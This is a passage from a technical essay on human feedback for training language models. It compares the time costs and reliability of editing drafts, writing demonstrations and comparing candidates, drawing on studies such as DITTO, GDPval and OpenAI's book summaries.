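A draft can also influence what people write, just as drafted labels may have influenced the people who examined agent traces. Participants in the email study edited GPT-4's drafts heavily. Their average edit distance was 0.43, measured as the number of characters a person adds, deletes or replaces relative to the text's length. Shaikh and colleagues take the large edits as a sign that demonstrations are an effective way to give feedback.

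Their published examples suggest that the drafts still had some influence on what participants wrote. In one, GPT-4 drafted an email to a friend about the film *Inception*. The participant discarded nearly every word and wrote about *Tenet* instead, but began by mentioning that the friend liked *Inception*. Another participant turned a general request for advice into a question about which faculty members were taking part in a programme, but the subject line still asked for help with preparing an application, which no longer matched the email.

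These are only two examples, and the study had no group that wrote without drafts. In a report, as with the old subject line, an editor might keep a structure or a choice of evidence that they would never have picked but don't think to question. To measure this, researchers could give some experts a draft and have others write from the same sources without one, then compare which points each group includes and which mistakes they share.

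Despite this drawback, drafts may still be worth using when they remind people of things they would have forgotten. As a precaution, the rater can list the necessary points before opening the draft. The list takes extra time, but it helps the rater find omissions, which are hard to notice by reading the draft alone.

### Which draft to edit

If a model produces several drafts, someone has to choose which one to correct, and people often choose differently. Jangra and colleagues showed three annotators 396 pairs of model-written texts, including reviews, blog posts and stories, and asked which text they would use to develop an answer. The annotators could choose one text, the other, a combination, either, or neither.

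Agreement was 40.0%, compared with 64.1% on which text better matched an author's style and 77.9% on which better covered the requested content. When the same annotators repeated the exercise on 129 items a month later, the figures were 38.5%, 61.5% and 73.6%. If the five options were equally popular, chance agreement would be 20% and the 40.0% would correspond to a kappa of 0.25. The true kappa is probably lower, because the annotators favoured answers that didn't pick one text over the other.

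The result suggests that developers shouldn't treat the choice of draft as a reliable comparison, since a rater may pick the worse draft because its faults are quicker to fix. The question didn't quite measure ease of editing, though, because someone might choose a text for its ideas and then rewrite it completely.

Disagreement about which draft to choose does less harm to edits than to comparisons. In a comparison, the choice is the label, so two raters who choose differently give contradictory labels. But two editors who start from different drafts can both produce good answers. A developer could let editors choose freely and use only the chosen draft and its edited version, without recording the other draft as worse.

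### When the model writes better than the person

DITTO assumes that the person's version always beats the model's. This assumption is reasonable for personal style, because nobody else can define how that person writes, but it is much weaker for professional work. In GDPval, graders judged GPT-5's deliverable at least as good as the professional's in about 39% of comparisons. Automatically labelling the professional's version as the winner would have contradicted the graders in all of those cases, and such contradictions would become more common as models improve.

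A reward model could also learn to recognise human writing instead of good writing. In one of DITTO's checks, GPT-4 distinguished an author's text from its own output 98.8% of the time. If every winner in a dataset comes from a person and every loser from a model, a reward model can use this difference to predict the labels without assessing quality. NVIDIA's pairs of good and bad edits reduce that risk because people worked on both versions.

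Shaikh and colleagues argue that DITTO can sometimes surpass the person it learns from. Their proof compares the trained model with an ideal one, which achieves the best possible balance between quality and staying close to the starting model. The balance is the ideal model's quality minus a penalty for its distance from the starting model. The trained model is better than the demonstrations if:

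ideal balance − average quality of demonstrations > α × (distance from ideal model − distance from starting model)

Both distances on the right side of the condition are measured from the trained model. For example, suppose the demonstrations average 7.0 for quality and the ideal balance scores 7.5, a difference of 0.5. Suppose also that the trained model's distance from the ideal, multiplied by α, is 0.8 and its distance from the starting model is 0.6 on the same scale, a difference of 0.2. The condition holds because 0.5 is greater than 0.2. The trained model's quality is 7.5 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 7.3, which is higher than the demonstrations' average.

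The condition is correct, but it doesn't help a developer predict when this will happen. It just rearranges the claim that the trained model's quality is higher than 7.0, and nobody can measure the distance to an ideal model they don't have. It also conflicts with the paper's earlier assumption that the person's way of writing achieves the highest possible average quality. If that were true, a model could beat a few particular demonstrations by luck, but it couldn't write better than the person on average.

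A more intuitive reason to expect some improvement is that pairs ranking later versions above earlier ones show a direction of progress, which a model might follow past the person's level. But in DITTO these pairs are only a tenth of each batch, and no pair ranks a model's text above the person's. The experiments also didn't test whether a model can exceed the person's level, because participants compared the five methods only with each other, not with their own emails.

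Editing answers this objection better than writing from scratch does, because a person doesn't have to write better than the model to correct one of its mistakes. A shop manager who couldn't have written the checkout program can still see that £20.05 is the wrong total for a £20 order with £5 delivery. The edited version keeps whatever the model did well, so it can be better than anything the person or the model would have produced alone.

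Developers still need to check that the changes are improvements, since an editor can also make a good passage worse. A second rater could compare the draft with the edit, using software that highlights the differences. If the editor changed three paragraphs of a forty-page report, the second rater would often need to read only those paragraphs and their sources. Because this review would cover just the changes, any error that both versions share would remain.

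## When writing or editing costs less than judging two candidates

An editor checks one candidate instead of two but also has to write. Whether this saves time depends on how fast people check text, how fast they write and how much of the draft they replace. At ordinary reading speeds, comparing two candidates is much quicker than writing a new answer. But if raters have to trace every claim to a source, comparing can take longer than writing.

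### How long each method takes

Five quantities are enough for a rough estimate:

- R is the source reading time in minutes.
- L is the length of each output in words.
- v is the checking rate, the words per minute at which a rater can read and verify a candidate.
- w is the writing rate in words per minute.
- e is the share of a draft that an editor rewrites.

The three methods then take:

time to compare = R + 2L/v

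time to write = R + L/w

time to edit = R + L/v + eL/w

R is the same in all three, so it doesn't affect which is quickest. Writing is quicker than comparing if L/w < 2L/v, which simplifies to v < 2w. Editing is quicker than comparing if e < w/v, and quicker than writing if e < 1 − w/v.

Suppose the outputs have 2,000 words, people write 20 words a minute and editors rewrite 10% of a draft. Leaving out source reading, the times in minutes are:

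| Checking rate | Comparing | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words a minute | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 30 words a minute | 133 | 100 | 77 |

At the slower checking rate, editing is quickest only because the draft needs few changes. If editors replaced 43% of it, which was the average edit distance in the email study, editing would take 110 minutes and writing from scratch would be quicker.

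Doubling the length of every output doubles the work after reading the source, but it doesn't change which method is quickest unless longer texts take more time per word to check, which they may well do. A rater looking for contradictions among 20 claims has 190 pairs to compare, while 200 claims make 19,900 pairs. Nobody checks every pair, but a rater who tried would take about ten times as long per word on the longer text. A writer also has to avoid contradictions but already knows what the report claims, so length may slow writing less than checking.

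The formulas apply when a person would write as much as the model did. If each candidate has 5,000 words but a person could answer the question in 1,000, writing is quicker than judging both candidates whenever the checking rate v is less than 10 times the writing rate w. At a writing rate of 20 words a minute, writing is quicker if the person checks fewer than 200 words a minute.

### Measured reading and writing speeds

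*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. Checking a text should be slower. In some old reading tests, students had to mark a word that didn't fit in each short paragraph. With college-level texts, they averaged 212 words a minute on one test and 130 to 154 on another. The students had no source to consult, so raters who verify facts will probably be slower still.

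In OpenAI's book project, Wu and colleagues suggested lengths for written summaries, typically between half the limit and the full limit. The limit for passages was 128 tokens, so their summaries had roughly 48 to 96 words. At four minutes each, that is a writing speed of 12 to 24 words a minute, with a midpoint of 18. Since comparing means checking two summaries, writing one would be quicker only if raters checked fewer than about 36 words a minute.

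The same raters took 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries, or around 96 words a minute if those summaries were about as long as the written ones. The readers who checked summaries against whole novels, claim by claim, spent over two hours on about 450 words, or 3.4 words a minute.

At 18 words a minute, writing 2,000 words takes 111 minutes. The other two methods would take:

| Checking rate | Basis for the rate | Comparing | Editing 10% |
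|---|---|---|---|
| 238 words a minute | Ordinary reading | 17 min | 20 min |
| 130 words a minute | Spotting a word that doesn't fit | 31 min | 26 min |
| 96 words a minute | Comparing summaries of book passages | 42 min | 32 min |
| 3.4 words a minute | Checking each claim against a novel | About 20 hours | About 10 hours |

The last row overstates the advantage of writing, because those readers had to quote evidence and OpenAI's raters didn't. Someone who had to support every sentence with a quotation would write much more slowly than 18 words a minute.

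A checking rate is also hard to interpret without a standard of accuracy. The lawyers who compared legal work would have needed to read about 750 words a minute to finish the outputs. Using that rate in the formula makes comparing look very quick, but only because the rate leaves out most of the checking.

### Passages, books and professional work

For book passages, the ratio of v to w doesn't depend on the estimated lengths. Writing one summary took four minutes and comparing two took 1.5, so v is about 5.3 times w, well above the break-even point of 2. Editing would have been quicker than comparing if raters had rewritten less than 19% of a summary, but Wu and colleagues give no times for edits.

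For whole books, a demonstration took roughly 13 hours, over 12 of which were spent reading. Comparing two short summaries also requires reading the book, so it should take just over 12 hours, only about 7% less. Checking both summaries as thoroughly as the readers who quoted evidence would add more than four hours, making the comparison take longer than the demonstration.

In GDPval, doing a task took 404 minutes and grading one for the first time took 109. Some of the grading time went on reading the request and files, which Patwardhan and colleagues don't report separately. Even if that reading took no time, judging speed (v) would be 7.4 times writing speed (w), and any reading time common to both figures makes the ratio higher. Comparing two outputs is therefore much faster than writing one. Editing would be faster than comparing only if the editor had to redo less than about 13% of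 the work. The value of w is so low relative to v because it includes research and calculation as well as writing.

A professional who wants a finished document has a different choice, because they can review a model's attempt and ask for another if it isn't good enough. If they keep trying until one succeeds, Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that the expected time is:

(model's time + review time) / win rate

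For GPT-5 this is (4 + 109) / 0.39, or about 290 minutes, compared with 404 for doing the task alone. For GPT-4o it is more than twice as long as doing the task alone, because the professional would review eight attempts on average before finding a good one. The calculation assumes each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. Patwardhan and colleagues think the estimate is too pessimistic, since people improve their instructions and get faster at reviewing.

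It also leaves out the option of repairing a failed attempt. When other experts looked at GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's, they most often rated them acceptable but subpar. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If repairing a losing deliverable took 30% of the time needed to do the task, a single attempt plus any necessary repairs would take about 187 minutes. The 30% is only an assumption, and the saving depends on the reviewer noticing what is wrong.

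### Sharing one reading of the source

A rater who reads the source once and ranks three candidates produces three comparisons. Reading the source takes R and checking each candidate takes L/v, so the total time is R + 3L/v, or R/3 + L/v per comparison. For book passages, this predicts about 1.6 minutes per comparison, close to the 1.8 minutes that Wu and colleagues measured.

Sharing can reverse the result. Take the slow checker from the first example, who checks 30 words a minute, and add a source that takes an hour to read:

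| | One label per reading | Three labels per reading, each |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 193 min | 87 min |
| Demonstration | 160 min | 120 min |
| Edit | 137 min | 97 min |

Comparing is the slowest method with one label per reading and the fastest with three. But as in the book project, three labels from one reading, whether comparisons or demonstrations, are worth less than three from separate readings.

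For a whole book, reusing one reading for several labels affects the time per label more than the choice between comparing summaries and writing them. A single comparison or written summary takes 12 or 13 hours. When a rater does three from one reading, each comparison takes just over four hours and each written summary takes about five.

### What 71.4% agreement implies about accuracy

A quick comparison is worth less if it is often wrong. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, that each rater finds it with probability p and that raters make their errors independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

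agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The experts in the dataset by Lv and colleagues agreed 71.4% of the time, which gives a p of about 83%. A choice between two equally likely answers carries one bit of information if it is always right. If it is right with probability p, it carries:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A rater with 83% accuracy provides only a third of a bit of information per comparison. If three such raters judge the same pair, their majority vote is right 92% of the time and carries about 0.6 bits. They would provide a full bit in total by judging three different pairs. A developer collecting training data may therefore gain more from additional pairs than from additional votes on the same pair, though for a test set, getting each label right may matter more.

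If errors are independent, 83% accuracy is a best case, because some pairs are harder than others. If the experts always chose correctly on 43% of pairs and guessed on the other 57%, they would still agree 71.4% of the time, but their accuracy would also be only 71.4%. A majority vote would then be no more accurate than a single rater. The share of unanimous verdicts would be the same in both cases, because with three raters and two options it depends only on how often pairs of raters agree.

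Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for a model trained on these labels, and say their model's 65.68% closes most of the gap. That limit is right if the experts are guessing on 57% of pairs. But if each expert is right 83% of the time on every pair, a perfect model would match the majority labels 92% of the time. Having the same experts judge some pairs again would help show which is the case.

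Adding votes also doesn't remove a bias that the raters share, because it makes the group's usual preference win more often, whether or not that preference is a good one. After researchers lengthened the weaker legal outputs, lawyers chose the "excellent" output in only 43.7% of comparisons. If every vote had that chance, a majority of three lawyers would choose it 41% of the time, and a majority of nine only 35%.

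Repeated votes also take a lot of time when the source is long. Three people comparing the same two book summaries would need more than 36 hours in total, since each has to read the book. In GDPval, three first-time comparisons would take 327 minutes, not much less than the 404 needed to do the task. A demonstration may need checking too, but its first draft requires only one reading of the source.

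### Why bits don't measure training value

In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, comparisons were at least as useful per label as demonstrations, even though a demonstration should be far more valuable when measured in bits. They estimate that a single demonstration could contain thousands of bits.

Many of the bits in a demonstration describe choices that don't matter. In the library example, someone might write "closes", "shuts" or "will be closed". Recording that choice takes bits, but learning it doesn't make the model's summaries more accurate. A fraction of a bit about a mistake the model still makes may be more useful than hundreds of bits about wording.

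A developer should compare how much each kind of label improves the model with how long it takes to produce. If a demonstration takes 6.5 minutes and a comparison takes 2.3, the demonstration has to improve the model 2.8 times as much to be worth the extra time. When a rater reads a whole book for each label, the demonstration has to improve the model only about 7% more than a comparison does. If writing takes 100 minutes and comparing takes 133, a demonstration is worth choosing even if it improves the model only 76% as much.

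These ratios need measurements from a small training run, since the value of each label changes as the model improves.

### Whether evaluation is easier than generation

AI researchers disagree about whether judging work is generally easier than doing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) assumes that it is for many tasks. Easier here means requiring less labour or effort, or fewer insights, though the paper also allows for more formal definitions from computer science. If the assumption is right, people can train a model to do things they couldn't do themselves, whereas demonstrations depend on the demonstrator's ability. Someone who judges only the outcome also doesn't have to work out which of an agent's steps caused it.

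Leike and colleagues gave yes-or-no questions as an exception to the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing it. If a model says only "yes" when asked whether a contract is valid, checking the answer takes as much work as answering the question. They argued that the assumption holds if the user also wants an explanation, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce. With long outputs, however, the explanation also adds to the text the rater must verify.

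Many tasks are easier to check than to do. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku puzzles, which take many attempts to solve but are trivial to check. It also mentions websites like Instagram, which take engineers years to build, while checking that they work is quick. The second example depends on what "work" means, because a short visit can show that photos load, but not that private messages are secure.

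Critics object that such examples are a biased selection. NP is, by definition, a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve, but this doesn't tell us about problems outside the class. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. Multiplying two large prime numbers is also easy, but there is no known fast way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors.

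Defenders reply that these examples compare making one thing of your choice with judging anything that someone might give you. In everyday work, people can refuse what they can't check. A client who doesn't understand a program can ask for a simpler one, and whoever multiplied the primes can supply them as proof. This reply is good for delegated work but weaker for comparisons, because raters usually have to choose between the two candidates. Even if they could reject both, they would still have spent time finding out that neither was easy to check.

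The disagreement is sharpest over hidden flaws. To confirm that a program is secure, a reviewer has to rule out flaws anywhere in it, because an attacker needs only one. A talk on AI oversight, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, acknowledges that people are bad at finding subtle bugs in large programs, but proposes that another model point out possible bugs, since confirming a bug is much easier than finding it. This helps a rater show that a candidate is faulty, but it doesn't show that a candidate is secure, because the model may have missed some bugs.

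One confirmed serious bug may be enough to settle a comparison, because the rater doesn't have to prove that either candidate is flawless. But the second model might find a bug in candidate A and miss the same bug in candidate B. The rater would then choose B for the wrong reason, even though every bug they confirmed was real.

Comparing two reports can take longer than writing one even if Leike and colleagues' assumption that evaluation is easier than generation is true. Someone who writes 20 words a minute and checks 30 needs 100 minutes to write a 2,000-word report and 67 to check one, but comparing two reports means checking both, which takes 133 minutes. This happens whenever the checking speed v is between the writing speed w and 2w.

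### Which conditions favour each method

Comparing is the best choice when checking is quick, for instance when tests can run the code or a reference answer shows which facts matter. It also works well when one candidate has an obvious fatal fault, since the rater can stop early. If the model already writes better than the available raters, training on their demonstrations could make it worse, but the raters may still recognise the better of two outputs. Comparing is also more worthwhile when raters can use one reading to judge several candidates, as long as they can keep the candidates apart.

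Writing an answer makes more sense than judging two candidates when a good answer is short but the candidates are long, or when both candidates contain many claims that are hard to trace. The writer can leave out claims they can't support, whereas a rater has to assess whatever the model wrote. Writing is also useful when the model never produces the kind of answer the developer wants, provided the writer is good enough at the task to be worth imitating.

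Editing works best on drafts that are mostly right and have faults an expert can find and fix locally. If v is five times w, editing is quicker than comparing as long as the editor rewrites less than 20% of the draft. A draft with the wrong structure will often need more rewriting than that, and an editor may think a draft with well-hidden errors is finished.

A developer can run a pilot to find out which case applies. The same experts would write some answers, edit some drafts and compare some pairs on similar tasks, while software separately records the time they spend reading sources. Some drafts and candidates should contain planted errors. The developer can then measure checking rates only for people who found, say, at least 80% of the errors. If nobody reaches 80%, the developer should give raters more time or better tools before collecting any of the three kinds of label at scale.
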